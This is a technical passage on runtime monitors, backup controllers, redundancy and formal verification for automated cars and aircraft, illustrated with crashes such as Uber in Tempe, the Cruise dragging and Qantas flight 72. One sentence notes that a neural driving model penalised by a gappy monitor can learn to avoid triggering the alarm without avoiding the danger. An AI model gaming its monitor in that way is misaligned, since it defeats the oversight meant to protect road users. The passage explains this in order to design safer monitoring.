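A backup controller that can only brake in its lane is easy to verify, but braking in lane is sometimes a poor choice. One that could steer to the hard shoulder would be harder to verify. In the black-box version by Mehmood and colleagues, the monitor checks each plan the backup controller produces, so the controller itself doesn't have to be verified.

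Suppose the driving model outputs a command to hold 30 m/s for the next tenth of a second. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, produces a plan that starts with that command and ends with the car stopped on the hard shoulder. The monitor simulates the plan. If the car stays safe throughout and can safely remain where it stops, the monitor stores the plan and the car carries out the plan's first command. If the plan fails the check, or the calculation takes too long, the car carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

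The car therefore always has a checked plan, however badly both controllers perform. Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction, starting from a safe plan. In their simulations, neural networks flying F-16s without the monitor caused a collision. With the monitor and its stored plans, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, so that a parked car never moved. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the driving model keeps control throughout. Both results depend on the simulation covering everything that could disturb the plan. For example, if another car stops on the hard shoulder after the monitor has approved a plan to go there, the plan is safe only if the simulation included that possibility. Choosing where a vehicle should end up after a cut-off is a separate design problem.

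In the neural version of Simplex, the network continues to calculate commands while the backup controller drives the rover. These commands have no effect on the rover, but a training program penalises the network for dangerous ones so that it learns to avoid them. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting positions, and the backup took over in 456 of the runs. They then tested the network without the backup from a separate set of 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network issued a command that would have triggered the switch from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970.

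In a pendulum experiment, some networks trained behind a filter that replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and used the safe command for training. These networks produced a dangerous command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty instead produced no dangerous commands. A carmaker that trains a driving model behind a protective filter should therefore test it without the filter, at least in simulation, because the model may have learned nothing about the dangers the filter removed.

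If the monitor has gaps, penalties can also teach a network to avoid setting off the alarm without avoiding the danger. Retraining in customers' cars would make this worse, because the maker would no longer know which version of the model its tests had covered. It would be safer to collect the rejected commands, retrain centrally and repeat the tests before sending out an update.

### The gap to the car ahead

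A monitor for real traffic needs a rule for moving obstacles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and leaves room for other people's reasonable mistakes. No rule can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

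Its rule for following another car in the same direction is

$$d = v_r t + \frac{a t^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- $d$, the smallest safe gap between the two cars
- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $t$, the rear car's response time
- $a$, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
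- $b_{\min}$, the least deceleration the rear car will then achieve
- $b_{\max}$, the greatest deceleration the front car might achieve

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Take two cars at 30 m/s with $t = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 5$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s²:

$$d = 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 - 56.3 \approx 58.4 \text{ metres}.$$

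If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² and everything else stays the same, the third term grows to 165.4 metres and the safe gap to 124.5. The guarantee therefore depends on a braking rate that the monitor can't fully observe. If a car keeps a gap of 58.4 metres because its software assumes 5 m/s², but worn tyres limit it to 3, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 20 m/s (72 km/h).

The original gap may still be large enough in rain, because rain affects both cars. If neither could brake harder than 3 m/s², the formula would require only 31 metres. The gap is dangerous when a car with poor brakes or tyres follows one with good ones.

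The front car may also stop faster than any brakes allow, for instance by hitting a lorry. The 58.4-metre gap assumes the front car travels another 56 metres while braking. If it stops instantly, the car behind hits it at about 24 m/s. To prevent this, a monitor would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle and keep 115 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could no longer flow normally, and want regulators to set the assumed values.

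Even without that extreme, the larger gaps would cut traffic flow by about half. At 30 m/s, counting 4.5 metres for each car, a lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour with 58.4-metre gaps and about 840 with 124.5-metre gaps. Other drivers would also cut into the larger gaps, and the monitor would have to slow the car again each time.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate by at most $a$ during the response time, then requires it to brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again. If the rear car always does this, it never hits a front car that brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides machine-checked proofs of rules like these.

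The formula doesn't depend on how the driving software works, so a monitor can apply it to a neural network. But under the arbitrary-output assumption, $a$ must be the highest acceleration the motor can deliver, even if the driving model normally uses less. For the motorway car that is 4 m/s², which increases the gap from 58.4 to 61.7 metres.

### Commands that are safe but unwanted

A car can keep every RSS distance and still drive to the wrong destination. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested monitors against such faults in a simple motorway simulator. Their faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted so much of its travel budget that it could no longer finish.

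Each monitor ran 108 times. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its task raised the completion rate to 73%, but it still let the car enter restricted areas in 15% of runs.

The most important instruction a vehicle's operators can give is to stop. A collision monitor won't detect that the driving model has failed to follow a request to pull over, so the monitor needs to receive the request directly. It can then start a timer and switch to the backup controller if the car hasn't begun to slow down in time. Geographical limits are almost as easy to check, but judging whether a detour is reasonable requires much of the driving model's knowledge.

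### Monitors in service

The standards body ASTM International has published a standard for aircraft systems of this type. Its 2021 edition, F3269-21, sets out how to use monitors and backups to bound complex functions that engineers can't verify by the usual methods. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition was based on Simplex, and the second also allowed other kinds of filter.

The standard's architecture allows for several backup controllers, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Designers must then decide what happens when two are needed at once. One experimental system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, which may mean crossing into forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. The same conflict arises in a car when it can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane.

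The best-known system in regular use is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at almost 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

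Its designers set three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, don't interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, reduce the safety margins for low flying or turn the whole system off.

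To find out which interventions pilots would consider a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention doesn't count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, the aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

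Carmakers can't copy all of this. The F-16 system supervises the pilot, and it makes sense for a conscious pilot to be able to overrule it. In a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the monitor supervises the driving model, so copying this requirement literally would let the driving model overrule its own monitor. The ground is also easier to avoid than traffic because it is mapped and doesn't move.

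The X-62A applies the idea to an AI pilot. In tests between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots didn't need to disconnect the software during them. If the aircraft's older limit-checking system ends a test automatically, a trained pilot takes over. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its backup controller has to control the car without one.

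Some production cars now have a comparable pair of systems. In January 2026 Nvidia described its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two sets running in parallel, an end-to-end network that does the main driving and a conventional, rule-based set that provides guardrails. Running in parallel doesn't by itself make them independent, so anyone assessing such a car needs to know whether they share an obstacle detector or a chip, and which one controls switching between them.

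### When the monitor depends on the driving model's perception

The greatest weakness of many monitors is that they get their list of obstacles from the driving model, so they miss any obstacle the model misses. One remedy, Perception Simplex, gives the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles.

As *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises, the monitor uses lidar and a conventional geometric program that groups laser reflections into solid objects without needing to recognise what they are. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the program to be guaranteed to find it. At distance $x$, the minimum height is $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program.

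If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.1 metres, for example, the program would be guaranteed to find a half-metre-high object only within 40 metres, so the 81 km/h limit for a clear view of 40 metres would apply. Above that speed, the car would have no guarantee against hitting objects of that height. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that the sensors work.

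The program can't determine which lane an object is in, so the car may stop for something it would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce these stops by letting the monitor use the driving model's lane markings. The monitor brakes for an object in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. When they made the driving model miss a stationary obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in every run without a monitor and in none with either monitor. When they put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car with Perception Simplex finished its route in only one of ten runs because it kept braking to a stop. When the monitor used the lane markings, the car finished seven.

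This improvement brings back part of the dependence that Perception Simplex removed. Safety standards normally bar a monitor from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane markings are acceptable because the driving model doesn't use them to detect obstacles, so a fault in obstacle detection can't spread through them. They also prove that the monitor must not use anything the obstacle detector relies on.

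In their test, however, one trained network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so fog or a gap in the training data could spoil both. Suppose both outputs are wrong, and that the lane error alone has a 50% chance of causing unsafe driving, the missed obstacle alone has a 90% chance, and the lane error has a 90% chance of misleading the monitor. By their formulas, the car would then drive unsafely in 95% of such cases without a monitor, 50% with Perception Simplex and just over 90% with *Synergistic Simplex*. These percentages are invented, but the example shows that the new monitor can lose most of its value when both outputs fail together.

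The design fails under the arbitrary-output assumption, because a driving model could prevent the monitor from braking by outputting a position two lanes away for an obstacle directly ahead. Taking the lane positions from a separate detector, or from a map and an independent position sensor, would keep the benefit without letting the model block braking in this way.

Sending information from the monitor to the planner is much safer than the reverse. In a second test, the monitor sent a conventional planner information about the obstacle it had missed, then checked the planner's new path before accepting it. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. Even a planner that didn't use the information couldn't make the car less safe, because the monitor would reject its path and brake.

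### The braking system that Uber switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system (ADS), and its safety driver was looking at a phone.

Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, with its own sensors, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber did this because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Uber could have dealt with both problems without disabling Volvo's system, and after the crash it kept that system on.

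Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber's software detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. When the delay ended, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian, and the software only began to slow the car and sounded an alert. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from her and travelling at about 19 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, ignoring brake lag, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph.

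Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was judging its own product, but the result is plausible. The self-driving system had trouble classifying her and predicting her path, whereas a monitor that only checks whether something solid is about to be in front of the car doesn't have to classify it.

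### Missed dangers and false alarms

Uber's delay was a crude response to the real problem of false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would brake unnecessarily almost 11 million times a year. If the monitor is needed once in 10,000 hours, false alarms outnumber genuine ones by about 360 to one.

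People respond to false alarms by switching the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. But a monitor that never raised a false alarm would almost certainly miss real dangers. Designers can set the threshold by comparing the harm of braking hard for nothing with the harm of failing to brake for a real obstacle, just as they compare harms to decide when a car should obey its driver. If missing the obstacle would be 100 times worse, the car should brake whenever the obstacle has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Even when a monitor follows this rule correctly, most of the obstacles it brakes for may not be real. The right threshold also depends on the traffic, because braking for nothing does much more harm with a lorry close behind than on an empty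 road.

Designers can reduce false alarms without giving up much protection. Making the monitor wait for two detections in a row filters out many momentary errors, and the motorway car travels only 3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This delay is a tenth of Uber's, and designers can compensate by having the monitor step in 3 metres earlier. A second type of sensor is more useful than waiting for errors that persist, such as a metal bridge that the radar repeatedly detects as an obstacle. The monitor can also cut the motor and brake lightly on weak evidence, and keep full braking for strong evidence or the last moment at which it would still work.

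## Keeping a second way to steer and stop

When the monitor cuts off the driving model, something else has to bring the vehicle to a safer condition. The designers have to choose this fallback beforehand, and enough hardware must still work to carry it out. So far the motorway car has braked in its lane, which is the easiest fallback to build but can leave the car standing in fast traffic.

### Choosing where to stop

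Braking in lane takes the motorway car about 4 seconds and 62 metres. Once it has stopped, the danger is a collision from behind. A following driver at 30 m/s who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking and another 56 while stopping, for a total of 101 metres. If the driver first sees the unlit car in the headlights at 60 metres, they hit it at about 26 m/s. The backup controller must therefore be able to turn on the hazard lights as well as apply the brakes.

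Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the backup controller has to detect vehicles beside and behind the car as well as steer. A car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway has to move about 7 metres sideways to reach the hard shoulder, which takes about 7 seconds at a gentle 1 m/s.

Suppose a car stops in its lane for ten minutes and 600 cars an hour use that lane, so 100 cars approach it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid it, the chance of a crash is about 1%. Pulling over is then safer if the manoeuvre has less than a 1% chance of causing an equally bad crash. These figures are invented, and the hard shoulder has its own risks, but the calculation shows why stopping in lane may be fine on a slow city street and a poor choice on a motorway.

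Continuing at low speed makes sense when the car is somewhere it shouldn't stop, such as a tunnel or a level crossing. If the car keeps moving at 10 m/s, a driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s needs a gap of 55 metres to slow to the same speed, compared with 101 metres to stop if the car is stationary. However, the backup then has to drive safely for 200 seconds to reach an exit 2 kilometres away.

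An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. As computers or sensors fail on an Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, the remaining computers respond in stages, dropping some of the limits they normally enforce and giving the pilots more direct control. If every flight-control computer on an A320 stops, the pilots can still steer roughly with the rudder pedals and a trim wheel while they try to restart the computers.

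The rules for cars leave much of this open. Questions remain about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UK paper from October 2026. According to another UK paper, the rules have no provision for reactivating the automated driving system (ADS) after a fault clears. So the rules don't specify when a stopped vehicle may move again, which was the critical decision in a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

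### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi's software had detected a person but wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision. The robotaxi then began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her.

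Pulling over is a reasonable response to a light knock on the side, because it clears the lane. But the robotaxi had already stopped, and it moved again based on a classification its software had just made in a confusing situation. Moving by mistake could also do far more harm than staying put by mistake. Suppose that driving off with somebody under the car is 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. The car should then move only if it's more than 99.99% certain that nobody is there, and few cars have sensors that cover the area underneath them.

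After contact with a person or anything the software can't identify, a better rule is to hold the brakes until a human has looked. A remote supervisor can look through the cameras, because a delay of a minute matters little once the car is standing still. The backup controller should hold the brakes, because if the driving software holds them, the same mistake can release them.

Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. Fortune reports that in early communication with some regulators, the company disclosed only that the car had stopped after hitting her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise published the firm's findings. It found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. An investigator judging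 a fallback needs a recording that continues until the vehicle comes to its final stop, because in this case the fallback caused part of the harm.

### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 involving cars stopped in live lanes. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a Ford F-350 pickup hit it from behind. The Tesla's driver also died.

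Florida troopers could not explain why the first car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with the US highway safety agency, NHTSA. The reports list driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the cars as stationary. Tesla redacted the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential.

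The published record therefore doesn't establish why either car stopped. The driver assistance may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped the car because the driver no longer responded to warnings. A part may have failed, or the driver may have stopped the car. Electrek writes that Tesla's data can explain the Florida stop, and the sealed part may too, but the word "engaged" alone does not. As Electrek notes, the reporting rule covers systems engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, so a report doesn't by itself show what was controlling the car when it came to rest.

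Nothing published shows that the drivers in these cases had stopped responding. If they had, the fallback would have worked as designed and still left the car in a deadly place. The risk to a stationary car is the same whatever stopped it, and it is greater when heavy vehicles are behind. A lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 135 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time.

### What the backup needs of its own

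Suppose the motorway car's driving computer goes dead in a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the backup controller brakes with the wheels pointing straight ahead, the car drifts outwards by roughly

$$\frac{62^2}{2 \times 500} \approx 3.8 \text{ metres}$$

before it stops, which is more than the width of a lane. Even a stop in lane therefore requires steering, and steering requires a path to follow.

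One solution is to store a checked path at every cycle while everything still works, as the black-box version of Simplex does. The backup controller needs only the wheel speeds and a sensor that measures how fast the car is turning to follow that path for four seconds. A longer manoeuvre, such as pulling over, needs cameras or radar that don't depend on the driving computer, because other vehicles will have moved since the car stored the path.

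The backup also needs its own power supply. If the brakes, steering and backup computer together draw 1.5 kilowatts for 30 seconds, they use 12.5 watt-hours, about 2% of what an ordinary 12-volt car battery might hold. But they also draw 125 amperes, and under that load the voltage of an old battery on a cold morning can drop far enough to restart the computer. Engineers should test the second supply under those conditions and make sure that a short circuit in the main supply cannot drain it.

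The backup needs its own network connection to the brake and steering units. Otherwise, a flood of messages that delays the brake pedal's signal could also delay the backup's commands.

Cars have long had two hydraulic brake circuits, each serving two wheels. Suppose one circuit alone can slow the motorway car at 4 m/s². If the other failed just as the monitor stepped in at 62 metres, the car would hit the queue at about 21 m/s. Stopping on one circuit would take 119 metres. Even if a circuit failed as often as once in 10,000 hours, the chance of that happening during a particular four-second stop would be about one in nine million, which is low enough that the designers don't have to require 119 metres at all times. But they can't accept a single cause, such as a power failure, that both creates the emergency and disables the circuit.

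A backup may also fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it, because it's idle on almost every trip. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 hours and a workshop tests it once a year, after 300 hours of driving. On average, it will be broken for 1.5% of the driving time. If the car tests it at the start of every one-hour trip, that falls to 0.005%. The test has to operate the real brakes and switches, since a computer that only checks itself may not detect a seized pump.

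### Two channels and the causes they share

A channel is a chain of parts, from sensor to actuator, that can do the job alone. Suppose a car has two channels, and each fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8},$$

or once in 100 million hours. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both channels, makes this result far too optimistic. If a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures is shared, then with $p$ as the failure probability of one channel, the probability of losing both is

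$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 2\%$, this comes to about 2 in a million per hour, nearly all of it from the shared part. That is 200 times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9 million hours |
| 2% | 500,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |
| All | 10,000 hours |

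Adding a third identical channel barely helps. It reduces the chance of all the channels failing independently to one in a trillion, but a shared cause still disables all three about twice in a million hours. Looking for shared causes is more useful. Examples include a common fuse, a connector that lets in water, a bad batch of chips, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each channel.

The weak point of the calculation is $\beta$, because double failures are so rare that engineers seldom have enough of them to measure it. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, they instead estimate $\beta$ by scoring the design on matters such as physical separation and differences between the channels, which usually gives a value between about 0.5% and 10%. It is worth checking how the result would change if $\beta$ were five times larger.

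If both channels run the same driving model, $\beta$ is close to 100% for the model's errors, because these are systematic faults. Giving each channel its own cameras lowers $\beta$ only slightly.

### Duplicating, voting and making the channels different

Two channels have a further problem when both are still running but disagree. If one requests a steering angle of 2 degrees and the other requests 40, comparing them shows that something is wrong but not which channel is faulty. The car can respond to any disagreement by stopping along a stored path that neither channel can now change. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a way to identify the faulty channel.

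A third channel makes a vote possible. In the usual arrangement, three channels perform the same calculation and a voter selects the output (Daniels, 2026, *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*). If a particle from space flips a bit in one channel, the other two outvote it. If the channels request steering angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 40 degrees, a voter that takes the middle value outputs 2.1, but one that takes the average outputs 14.7, which would steer the car off the road.

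Three channels with a vote can be less reliable than two. The vote fails when any two channels fail, and there are three such pairs, so with the same figures its probability of failure is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, compared with $10^{-8}$ for two channels. But the two-channel figure assumes that a failed channel always detects its own failure and goes silent. Voting doesn't need that assumption, though it does need the voter to work.

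Duplication and voting don't help if every channel makes the same mistake. Diverse designs are meant to prevent this by having different teams build the channels, with different chips, programming languages or methods. Researchers have tested whether this makes software errors independent.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. Twenty-three programs gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed.

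But their errors were not independent. If they had been, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as calculating an angle when three points lie on one line.

By their counts, three programs picked at random from the 27 and voting by majority would have failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed about 650 times less often. Using different programs therefore helps, but a maker can't multiply two programs' failure rates to get the chance that both fail together. Critics objected that students are not professional engineers, which might change the numbers, but a maker would still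 have to show that its own teams' errors were independent.

Two driving models from different companies may be less diverse than those 27 programs. If neither was trained on recordings of an overturned lorry, both may miss one, even if their networks differ. It makes more sense to vary what the channels measure and how they decide. A camera with a neural network and a lidar with a geometric program share fewer weaknesses, although both will fail if their common specification is wrong.

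### When one component sends conflicting messages

Voting relies on every unit counting the same votes. Suppose the motorway car's brake unit and steering unit each switch from the driving computer to the backup controller if the computer's regular message arrives more than 10 milliseconds late. If the computer slows down, a message may arrive so close to the limit that it is on time by the brake unit's clock but late by the steering unit's. The backup then steers towards the hard shoulder while the driving model still controls the speed and keeps the car at 30 m/s.

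This is a Byzantine fault, in which a faulty component appears different to different parts of the system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. They showed that with ordinary messages, a system needs at least $3f + 1$ participants to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so it needs at least four to tolerate one.

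Three computers are too few because a healthy one can't always tell which of the others is faulty. For example, computer A sends an order to B and C. B receives "brake", but C reports that A ordered it not to brake. If C is faulty, B should brake, because A is healthy and ordered it to. If A is faulty, B only has to do the same as C. B can't distinguish these cases, so it has to follow the order it received. If A is the faulty one, C is in the same position and doesn't brake, so the two healthy computers do opposite things.

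With a fourth computer, D, the three that receive A's order can exchange reports of what they received and follow the majority. If A is faulty, B, C and D are working correctly and all have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If C is faulty, A sent everyone the same order, and B and D each have two correct reports against C's false one. Three computers are enough if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, because C then can't misreport what A sent.

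Four computers are a lot for a car. A cheaper solution is to place one switch between the driving computer and all the actuators, so that the brakes and steering can't follow different controllers. That makes the switch critical, and it should connect the backup whenever it loses power or its own signals stop. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the driving computer may send each unit whichever message does the most damage, so a design in which each unit selects its own controller is hard to defend.

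### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 twice pitched down off Western Australia. It had three units measuring its speed, altitude and angle to the air, and only one was faulty. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how that one unit could still make the aircraft pitch down.

The flight-control computers compared the angles from all three units. When the values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled single false readings very well. But unit 1 was producing repeated spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers used the false angle. They commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt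 to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

More flight-control computers would not have helped if they applied the same rule to the same data. The faulty unit also marked its false readings as valid, probably because it sometimes attached one measurement's label to another's value. Its built-in tests checked for other problems. The ATSB could not determine what started the fault and had too little evidence to say whether a particle from space was involved.

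Reviews, simulations and a safety assessment in the early 1990s all missed the weakness in the rule. The weakness caused one upset in over 28 million flight hours, or about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, so this rate was within the allowed $10^{-7}$ per hour. An aircraft can therefore meet its safety target and still have a design error that injures more than a hundred people. Airbus later redesigned the rule.

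The motorway car's monitor could have a similar weakness. If it brakes only after two detections in a row, to filter out momentary errors, a sensor that drops every second reading could keep it from ever braking. Engineers should test every such filter with faults that repeat at the filter's interval, since those are the most likely to get past it.

### The A320 correction of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators, reports that the pitch-down lasted four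 to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The A320 has two ELACs, and according to BEA's notice, the upset probably happened during a switchover between them. Engineers often test that each channel of a redundant system works alone, but the switchover between channels also needs its own tests.

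On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might be affected. The regulators' emergency orders required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft might need the work, at three hours each. According to the directive, the work was urgent because an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

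The cause is still not settled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, calls a computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The Belgian solar research centre SIDC disputes the role of the sun because no burst of solar particles was under way in late October. It considers a cosmic ray from further away more likely. Daniels, who helped write the main standard for aircraft software, guesses that the new software included a function that the other channels did not cross-check.

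If a particle did flip a bit, that was a random fault, but the vulnerability to it was systematic because every aircraft with the same hardware and software had it. Software can reduce such a vulnerability. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of each critical value, one of them with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

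For about two-thirds of the affected jets, airlines only had to return to the previous version of the software, industry sources told RNZ (2025). Returning to it was quick because it already existed and had a long record. But according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the suspect update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so removing it presumably removed that protection.

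Regulators can ground airliners for a few hours, but keeping a million private cars parked is much harder. If the bad release is in the brake unit of a by-wire car, the owner can't avoid it by switching off driver assistance. A carmaker can at least prevent one release from reaching both channels at once by updating them some weeks apart. During those weeks, the new version of one channel has to work with the old version of the other, so the maker also has to test that combination, including the switchover.

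## Proving the monitor and its computer correct

A fault in the driving model matters less when a monitor can cut the model off. A fault in the monitor removes that protection in every car that runs the same release. Testing may find such a fault but can't show that none is left. Because the monitor, the switch and the backup controller are short programs, engineers can apply a stronger method, formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

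### What a specification looks like

Testers can work with a loose requirement such as "the robot should not collide with obstacles" and decide afterwards whether a gentle bump against a bin counts. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a proof needs a formula precise enough to settle such cases in advance. But a single proof can cover every speed up to any maximum, whereas a test runs one version of the software at one speed.

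Let $d$ be the distance from the car to a stopped obstacle, $v$ its speed and $B$ the deceleration its brakes can provide. In the notation that Mitsch and colleagues use, a specification for the motorway car could be

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2B} \;\rightarrow\; [(\textit{control};\ \textit{motion})^*]\; d \ge 0.$$

The left side describes a car that has enough room to brake to a stop. The asterisk means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole line means that a car which starts with enough room never ends up past the obstacle, however long it drives.

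*Control* is the program and *motion* is the set of equations for a moving car. The formula needs both because a program can send the right brake command too late. The notation also lets engineers include the arbitrary-output assumption in a proof, by writing "any value between these limits" where they don't know what a component will do.

### Checking every state

Model checking suits designs with a limited number of states. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has visited every state the design can reach. If a state breaks the specification, the checker prints the steps that led to it.

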